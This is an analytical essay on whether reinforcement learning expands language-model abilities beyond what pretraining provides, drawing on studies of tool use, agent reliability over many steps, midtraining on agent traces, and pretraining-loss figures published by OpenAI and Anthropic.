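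A skill that takes few bits to store can be very hard to find. For example, a 20-digit lock code takes only about 66 bits to store, but nobody could find it by trial and error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes the capacity a model uses while searching from the capacity it needs for the result. The paper trains a full-sized teacher with RL, then compresses what it learned into a tiny addition to a student model. In mathematics, this method earned about 10 percent more reward than applying RL directly for the same number of training steps.

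So the practical limit on skills comes from a lack of successful attempts, rather than from the amount of information in the rewards. This limit is much less firm than the one on facts, because it moves when a model learns to combine skills it already has. In the chess experiments, better-pretrained models gained more from the same RL, which suggests that pretraining also limits how much skill a given amount of RL can add.

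### What search tools change

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store the museum's opening year. Li cites earlier findings that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that models fail to recall, and these facts take the most parameters to store. Search can also correct bad recall. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with search to check every fact mentioned in Gemini's reasoning. Traces with invented facts were much more likely to end in a wrong answer, and choosing among traces without them improved accuracy.

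Search works best when the model can identify what information it is missing. A model that is confident in a wrong date is unlikely to search for the right one. Calderon and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with reasoning, which a model has to start before it can tell whether reasoning was needed. A proof may also depend on a theorem whose name the model has never seen, and the model would have to recognize from the structure of the problem that such a theorem might exist. The reasoning traces showed that recalling some facts helps a model recall related ones, and a model that had stored few related facts would have less information to use in a query.

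Calderon and colleagues argue that stored knowledge remains essential for fluency, speed and integration across contexts. They didn't test this, but the claim about speed makes sense because a long solution may draw on hundreds of small facts about a programming language or a branch of mathematics. A model that had to look up each one would be slow and would fill its input with search results. Search can also supply written procedures, such as a manual or a worked proof, but the model still has to carry out the steps. RL can train a model to carry them out and to search at the right moment.

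Search lets a model use written facts it hasn't stored, so for facts a tool can reach, the practical limit becomes cost. Storing more facts takes a larger model, which costs more to run on every token, even when those facts aren't needed, while a search adds cost only when the model makes one. Developers therefore have good reason to leave rare facts to search and use pretraining for facts a model needs at almost every step.

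## Do agentic and long-horizon tasks break the limit?

Search is one of several tools developers now give models. A coding agent can read and edit files, run a program and look at the error message, and may take hundreds of such steps to finish a task. Most of the evidence so far comes from problems a model solves in one uninterrupted response, and it may not carry over to agents. A tool returns information the model didn't have when it started. A long task also gives the model many chances to go wrong, so success depends heavily on how reliable each step is.

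### How small improvements add up over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The attempt then succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 7 in a trillion |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A model that gets 95 percent of its steps right can do the individual steps, but in practice it will never finish a 500-step task. At 99 percent it finishes about once in 150 attempts, and at 99.9 percent it finishes more often than not. The length of task that models can complete may therefore grow quickly while their reliability per step improves only a little.

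In Wu and colleagues' idealized account of RL, training multiplies the odds of success by some factor. Raising per-step accuracy from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the odds of a correct step by about five, a modest change, but it multiplies the odds of completing the 500-step task by about 900 million. This brings the task within the practical ceiling, though someone who holds the elicitation view can fairly say that the model only became more reliable at steps it already knew.

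A program that checks each step could produce the same effect as RL without any training. If it detected every bad step immediately, a model that gets 95 percent of steps right could retry each failed step once. That would raise its reliability per step to 99.75 percent and its success rate on 500-step tasks to about 29 percent. Such programs are rare, though. Tests that detect failures in a finished program usually can't detect that an agent has spent its last 20 steps reading the wrong file.

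The formula also leaves out recovery. An agent that sees a failed test and fixes the cause can still succeed. If an agent gets 95 percent of steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99 percent per step, and its success rate on 50 steps rises from 7.7 to about 60 percent. So RL could greatly improve performance on long tasks by teaching a model to repair its mistakes, even if the model still made just as many.

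Compounding also makes it harder for RL to get started, because the reward usually depends on the whole attempt. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes RL on chains of five operations, using the string functions of Yuan and colleagues. Direct RL never produced a correct result, even with twice the generation budget. After a short round of SFT on chained examples, which didn't have to be perfect, RL improved steadily. On programs that combined three Python functions, direct RL did make progress, reaching 54.3 percent with the full budget. RL after the same kind of SFT reached 55.6 percent with half the budget.

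### What a tool adds without any training

Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools free a model from the limit Wu and colleagues derived. Their proof uses a function whose output nobody can predict without computing it, like an idealized cryptographic hash function. If the output has 256 bits, a model that can only write text has to guess it, with about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. A model with a tool that computes the function can get the output by calling the tool.

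The second argument is about length, and it matters more in practice. A model can use a few dozen tokens to write a program that checks ten million numbers. If it worked through the same checks in prose, it would reach its length limit long before it finished. For any limit on length, there are methods that a model can use only by writing a program and having a tool run it.

Both arguments compare the same language model with and without the tool, so they don't concern RL. The experiment tests RL and the tool together. Lin and Xu used RL to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, then compared it with the original model working in text alone. They gave each model 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. The trained model solved about 79 problems (15.4 percent) that the original couldn't, and failed about 9 (1.8 percent) that the original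 could solve. It also kept a lead of about 9 percent on the problems least suited to computation.

The experiment didn't test the original model with the interpreter but without RL, so the whole gain could have come from the tool. If it did, the result wouldn't support the claim that RL adds capability, but it would still mean that pretraining alone doesn't determine what the finished system can do. Using the tool more often isn't enough to improve accuracy. When Lin and Xu changed the training to favour earlier use of code, the model ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy didn't measurably change.

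### Agents before and after RL

To separate the effect of training from that of the tool, researchers have to give the tool to both models. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the same search tool to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one fine-tuned on worked solutions to 200 questions, and one trained with RL on the same 200 questions. They tested all three on 100 questions that need two searches in sequence. For example, an agent has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

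With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 questions, the RL-trained model 81 and the fine-tuned model 73. With one attempt, the original model scored 36.3 percent and the RL-trained model 33.5 percent. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, where RL helped with one attempt but the base model caught up when given many attempts. On mathematics problems without tools, the original and RL-trained models each solved 84 out of 100.

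The margin is small: RL gained five of the two-search questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 percent of the time. Questions with two independent searches also split five to one, and the probability for both sets combined is about 4 percent. Failing 64 attempts shows only that the original model's chance of success was probably below 5 percent, and ordinary RL can readily improve success rates of a few percent.

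Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting, meaning that RL shifted probability towards strategies the original model already used. The RL-trained agent didn't benefit from longer chains of searches than the original did. Across 64 attempts per question, it still tried about 45 different sequences of queries, against 40 for the original and 15 for the fine-tuned model. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SFT widened the range of problems a model could solve and RL narrowed it, so neither method has the same effect in every setting.

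*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on a wider range of tasks. The study used RL to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write programs and revise them after seeing test results, call software tools, query databases, and play FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The RL-trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. They also did better on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic set of command-line tasks.

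The lead depended on how many turns the agent had, where a turn is one action and the response to it. The table shows the share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before → after RL | All turns, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 → 31.9% | 58.5 → 78.0% |
| Programming | 42.8 → 31.5% | 56.8 → 66.5% |
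| Tool calls | 4.8 → 3.8% | 37.8 → 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8 → 27.0% | 40.8 → 49.4% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter model's next actions in identical situations before and after RL. RL had taught these agents to recover from mistakes rather than to make fewer of them. It improved the next action in only 47 percent of the programming situations and 43 percent of those in FrozenLake, but in 67 and 66 percent after the researchers deliberately introduced a mistake. After these mistakes, the RL-trained model finished 38.5 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the starting model.

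The weaker early actions seem to be a side effect of training with a high turn limit. When the researchers varied the limit at random during RL, the larger model solved 45.5 percent of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns and did as well as before with the full number.

In another of their measurements, the RL-trained model gave the full text of a successful Terminal-Bench run about 10⁹⁹ times the probability that the starting model gave it. The starting model gave the individual actions nearly as much probability as its own, but the small differences compounded over the run. This ratio doesn't show how often the starting model would solve the task, because it covers one exact sequence of words and the model could have solved the task in many other ways. Measuring its success rate requires running it on the task.

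These results refute the idea that a starting model always catches up given enough attempts. They are a weak test of the practical ceiling, though, because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average can still fail 128 in a row. The starting models had also already been trained beyond pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through instruction training, and Alibaba uses the names Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for post-trained models, adding "Base" to the names of the versions that haven't been post-trained.

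Evidence from larger models comes mainly from developers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 agent on another developer's trillion-parameter model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that both average performance and the best result from several attempts rose during RL on software tasks. Cursor concludes that RL did more than reweight a fixed pool of solutions. However, reweighting can also improve the best of several attempts by making very rare successes more common, and the results come from the company's own tests. In the chess experiments, where the model got no feedback between moves, Shen and colleagues found that RL contributed more directly to pass@1, while pass@k depended more on the scale of pretraining.

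### How much the agent learned before RL

Many developers of modern agents midtrain the model at length on code repositories and traces, which are records of other agents at work, before starting RL. If the model has already seen thousands of agents run a test, read the error and try again, a defender of the pretraining limit can argue that RL may only be bringing out that habit.

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA measured what such midtraining contributes. They note that ordinary pretraining data contain almost no agent interactions. They gave one model 100 billion tokens of midtraining with traces, another the same amount without traces, and a third no midtraining. They then put all three through identical SFT and tested them on tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real problems reported in software projects.

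| Midtraining | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@3 | Multilingual, pass@1 | Multilingual, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 69.8% | 55.9% | 72.7% |
| Without traces | 60.5% | 72.6% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| With traces | 63.5% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 74.0% |

Traces made up only a tenth of the data but produced most of the gain in pass@1. In a longer experiment, 500 billion tokens raised pass@1 on the multilingual test from 55.8 to 62.8 percent and pass@3 from 72.3 to 77.0. Each comparison is a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* recounts that OpenAI stopped reporting results on the Python-only "Verified" set after finding that frontier models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. Singhal and colleagues filtered their midtraining data against the benchmark. They also tested a larger model on DeepSWE, a set of long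 tasks written from scratch, where 280 billion tokens of midtraining raised the score from 11.7 to 15.7 percent.

Even a short period of agentic midtraining can improve agent performance. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agentic midtraining tokens, and a significant part of the improvement came within the first 34 billion of 340 billion tokens.

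This evidence supports the first half of the reply, that much of an agent's skill is in place before RL. There is less evidence here on the second half, whether midtraining also limits what RL can add. Few studies vary midtraining and then measure the results of RL. Cursor did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It trained three versions with different amounts of additional training on code, then put each through the same small SFT stage and the same RL run. The versions with lower loss on code got higher rewards after RL. This agrees with the chess results, but it comes from three versions of one model.

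Singhal and colleagues ran only 20 steps of RL. The midtrained model started about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and kept that lead. Neither model improved much, so the test can't show whether midtraining increases the gain from RL. RL did take less compute after midtraining, because the midtrained model wrote 12 percent fewer tokens per attempt. Midtraining also improved loss on code and traces, but the team found that this loss didn't track results after SFT closely enough to guide choices between data mixes. That doesn't conflict with Cursor's finding, because Cursor's three versions used different amounts of the same recipe.

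RL can also improve a model after it has imitated successful agents as closely as it can. *CodeScout* (2026) describes agents that search a code repository for the parts relevant to a problem. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 successful runs from a 14-billion-parameter agent brought its training loss almost to zero. Its reward still rose steeply for about 20 steps of RL before levelling off.

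The midtraining reply also changes what the ceiling view claims. A developer can give a model the agent habits it lacks by midtraining it on a few hundred billion tokens, far fewer than pretraining takes, so the lack of those habits isn't a limit set by the original pretraining. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes generating agent traces for midtraining in bulk by running agents on software tasks, and NVIDIA reuses runs from earlier teacher models. Those agents had probably been through RL, in which case some of what a new base model "already knows" is what RL taught an older model.

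### Tasks that don't allow cheap practice

Software suits this kind of training unusually well because a developer can copy a project and let many agents work on it at once. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 16 tasks for each update in its software-engineering RL, with 64 attempts per task and up to 200 turns per attempt. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, 64 attempts include at least one success 47 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for 16 attempts.

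The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), argues that progress depends as much on whether a domain is "grindable" as on whether a program can check the result. In a grindable domain, many copies of an agent can attempt the same task in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset.

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. The results are easy to check, such as whether an order went through, but he finds progress much slower than in coding or mathematics. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular sites and applications, but this currently takes a lot of human labour. He expects computer use to improve quickly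 once coding models can build accurate copies themselves.

He also mentions two other causes. Pretraining includes far less high-quality multimodal data, such as images and video, than text, and video fills a model's context much faster. So the slow progress alone doesn't show whether the limit comes from pretraining or from the RL environments.

Screen recordings and copied websites can partly make up for each other. More recordings in pretraining or midtraining would raise the model's success rate, and copied websites would raise the number of attempts a developer can run. With a thousand attempts at a task, RL can start from a success rate of about one in a thousand, but with only 20, the model already has to succeed about one time in 20. To find out which matters more, researchers could train models that differ only in how much screen data they were trained on, then give them all the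 same RL on the same copied sites. Without that experiment, the best evidence will be whether computer use improves when developers add copied sites without changing the earlier training.

For some tasks, neither remedy would be enough. Patel gives the examples of building a company, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. An attempt takes months or years in the real world, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with small changes to learn which decision mattered. In his view, the limit in such domains comes from the learning method, which needs far more examples than a person does, rather than from the base model or a shortage of simulators.

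Developers are betting that skills learned in thousands of repeatable environments will transfer to these tasks. Patel calls that an open empirical question. He is doubtful partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models can get worse when they handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Small experiments do show some transfer to longer problems. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved on problems with up to 20, but that is a much smaller jump than going from practising on software tasks to running a company.

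Agents that practice in resettable environments may also learn the wrong habits for some real work. The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained improved mostly by recovering from mistakes, and their individual actions were often no better than before. Recovery is useful in programming, where a failed test does little harm, but much less useful when the first mistake is a bank transfer or a deleted database that the agent may be unable to undo.

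## Has frontier progress followed pretraining?

Researchers can vary one stage of training at a time in small models, but nobody outside the largest developers can do this with the most capable ones. The history of those models is a rougher test. In 2024 and 2025, pretraining at the leading companies seemed to stall while they invested heavily in RL. If a base model sets a limit that RL soon reaches, reasoning models should have stalled shortly afterwards. Outsiders could only guess at the state of pretraining until late 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published measurements of it.

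### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

After GPT-4's release in March 2023, many people expected a much larger and dramatically better successor within a couple of years. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that developers instead kept releasing smaller models that matched or beat their older large ones. For example, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks. But Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for 2024, never appeared. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations. The Information reported that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, codenamed Orion, improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

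The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed these accounts. It claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as its scale predicted, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help compute its rewards. Large models also cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI suggests that both explanations are probably partly true, because a company with a dramatically better model would have sold it at a high price. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for access to the strongest version of o1.

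OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organization Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet). GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before.

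A shortage of chips explains part of this. Keeping to the old trend would have taken a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. The company also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

RL also let labs improve models with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less total compute by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Doing more post-training on GPT-4.5 itself would have taken more testing and high-quality data, and competition left OpenAI little time. So the pause in scaling shows only that larger pretraining runs were a poor use of scarce chips that year, not that they had stopped working.

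xAI's Grok 4 is harder to explain away. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had seen, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame weaker algorithms, which would mean that the quality of pretraining matters as well as its size.

### What the developers measured

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on a fixed, held-out snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which plots OpenAI's losses next to Anthropic's and discusses the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on development.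 The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 read individual values from these charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The table below compares OpenAI's losses with two measures of the finished models' capabilities. The first is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The second, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. The task lengths are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

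| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | METR task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | – | 3 hours |
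| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 | – |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | – | – |

The reports agree where they overlap. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same index scores for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. OpenAI puts the model it credits with "groundbreaking results" in mathematics at about 0.76, which fits the 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw guesses from the chart's labels that this model is either Astra or an internal model with the same base.

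Another check comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the steeper line back from Astra's 0.761 gives roughly 0.88 for February, close to the published values for 2023 to 2025. These comparisons can reveal a misread chart, but not a mistake in OpenAI's own measurements.

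### Progress without much better base models

Most of the slow decline in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the two years from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by less than 0.01.

Capability also barely changed in the first of those years. Epoch AI's own version of the index puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo at 127.6. Scores then rose. By GPT-5.2, in December 2025, they were about 28 points above GPT-4's, though OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between the two models.

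METR's task lengths show a similar pattern. Lee says GPT-5.2's estimate was half of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 6 hours. Task length therefore grew about 90-fold (six and a half doublings) between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, compared with eightfold (three doublings) between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss fell by 0.08. The longest estimates are very uncertain, with METR's range for Opus 4.6 running from 5 to 66 hours, but no plausible error is large enough to mean that task length stopped growing after GPT-4.

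Small reasoning models also overtook large older ones. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores 139.8, about 14 points above GPT-4. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so its higher score isn't necessarily due to RL making up for a weak base model.

The slowdown in pretraining therefore didn't stop reasoning models from improving, at least for the roughly two years it lasted. They also didn't appear to be near a limit at the end of that period, since the task length METR measures doubled in the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Progress might have been even faster with better base models, but there is no way to tell from the record.

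It is less clear that RL on long written reasoning started the climb. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a statistical estimate that METR's task lengths most likely began to grow faster around late April 2024, months before OpenAI previewed o1. Several models that don't write out long reasoning also fit the faster trend. One suggestion in the discussion is that developers were already using RL with checkable rewards, but without the long reasoning that later came with it. People suspected this at the time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering.

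Pretraining data may also have improved in ways that OpenAI's loss doesn't capture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and the newer designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and gains on those don't necessarily make a model much better at predicting OpenAI's code.

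### Models that seem to share a base

Comparing models built on the same base isolates the effect of post-training more directly. DeepSeek has confirmed that its V3 chat model and R1 share a base. Outsiders have to infer which OpenAI and Anthropic models do, and the newly published losses make this much easier. Two separate pretraining runs could reach the same loss by coincidence, but a similar loss matters more for this comparison than a shared origin.

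| Earlier → later model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 0.904 → 0.904 | 127 → 142.5 | Inferred from nearly equal loss |
| o1 → o3 | 0.904 → 0.902 | 142.5 → 149 | Inferred, less certain |
| Claude 3.5 → 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 → 0.279 | 130 → 132.9 | Inferred from nearly equal loss |
| Claude 3.6 → 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 → 0.279 | 132.9 → 140.5 | Inferred from nearly equal loss |

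OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10.5 points in eight months, and its chart shows no change in loss. Most of Anthropic's gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model that could reason at length before answering.

GPT-4.5 is the opposite case, because OpenAI improved the base model but didn't train it as a reasoning model. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher, so larger-scale pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because o1 had already gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o without a better base.

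The comparisons in the table reflect everything that happened after pretraining, including SFT and the extra computation a reasoning model uses on each answer. They may also reflect help from larger pretrained models. If SemiAnalysis is right, Claude 3.5 Opus wrote some of the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI used Orion in the same way. In that case, some benefits of the large pretraining runs reached users through smaller models whose base model hadn't changed.

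These figures are consistent with Pachocki's view that RL only elicits latent abilities, as in his example of GPT-4's written reasoning. But they show that a base model can have a great deal of latent ability for RL to elicit. Anyone forecasting o3's abilities from its base model's loss would have expected a model about as capable as GPT-4o.

The same problem appears in more recent models. OpenAI's chart shows GPT-5.5 with a loss close to that of GPT-4.5, a model from 14 months earlier. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but their differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nobody has suggested that these two models share a base, so this comparison is based only on their similar loss.

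Inferences from timing are less reliable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) examines a METR graph of Anthropic's scores on which two internal models have the same dates as public ones, and infers that each pair are different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the rate METR estimates for Anthropic. If the inference is right, variation between versions of one model is small compared with the gains in the table.

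### When loss began to fall quickly

OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI systems helping with the work. gw similarly thinks that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the accumulated improvements, and then scaled up in quick steps on chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud had finished pretraining by late March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

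OpenAI's models don't seem to have improved much faster once loss began to fall quickly, though they should have if loss drove capability at a steady rate. From GPT-4o to o3, while loss stayed flat, Anthropic's index rose at about 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year. That second period includes most of 2025, before loss began to fall quickly, so the average may hide a faster rate at the end. But 机器之心 reports that METR reached a similar conclusion from the Epoch index, whose rise hasn't sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

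The size of the gain is also hard to predict from loss. If scores had kept rising at the same rate per unit of loss as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to Astra would have added about 50 points on its own. The actual gain was little more than half that, even with a year and a half of additional post-training.

One explanation is that RL may have produced its largest gains in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining may have kept progress going as those gains became harder to find. Epoch AI's researchers had expected something like this. Transformer quotes them as saying in 2025 that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL each model received, so the same figures could also reflect steady gains from RL and a modest contribution from pretraining.

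Anthropic's figures look more favourable to pretraining.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
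| Claude Fable 5.1 | Summer 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but they were measured differently, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's base models are better. The changes over time are more informative. The index rose about 16 points a year while loss stayed at 0.279; about 23 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, as loss fell to 0.250; and more than 30 a year from Fable 5 to the November model, as loss fell to 0.225. Comparing a public model with an internal one could exaggerate the last rate, since companies finish models before they release them. But the effect is probably small, because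 the internal model of August scored only 1.2 points above Fable 5.1.

The clearest jump came with Mythos Preview. According to leaked drafts described by The Decoder, it is larger than Anthropic's Opus models and very expensive to run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own graph to estimate a rise of about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, an increase that previously took about six months. A natural explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model with more pretraining. dprkay finds that the data fit such a jump well if the later trend is also about 1.6 times as steep as before.

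The next step, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, suggests a large role for post-training. Fable 5 came out two months later with the same reported loss. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates Mythos Preview's score at about 161, and Fable 5 scores 169.9 on the December chart. If both scores are on the same scale, Anthropic gained about 9 points without a measurably better base model. But Anthropic may have revised its index between the two scores, and the 161 is an estimate by eye.

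Anthropic also seems to have expanded its RL later than OpenAI, which would make the two causes hard to separate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that each company's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast at one point, OpenAI's in the second half of 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't also come from large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later. One possible answer is that Anthropic's base models improved considerably between February 2025 and April 2026, as the new loss figures show, but this doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

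METR suggests that another cause is Anthropic's growing use of AI in research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that the company's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 on certain tasks, and that this use of AI could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI can speed up work on both pretraining and later training, so the finding doesn't show which stage produced the gains.

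Better pretraining at Anthropic didn't require record amounts of compute. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Capability could therefore track the quality of pretraining and have little to do with how much compute it uses, and you can't separate the two on a chart of loss by date. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead.

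Even the claim that capability rose quickly in 2026 depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI for research. In that data, the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, and lower pretraining loss doesn't seem to have brought a matching improvement on that work.

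### How much the loss figures can show

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file takes 1,000 old tokens or 950 new ones. A model with a loss of 0.91 on the old tokens would have a loss of about 0.96 on the new ones without getting any worse. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 6 percent, not the apparent 1 percent. So pretraining may have progressed more in 2023 and 2024 than the flat part of the chart suggests. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, because they use the same tokenizer.

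Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Random error is probably a minor problem, because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy file lowers all their losses. A greater worry is that one company's code may not represent what the models learn in general.

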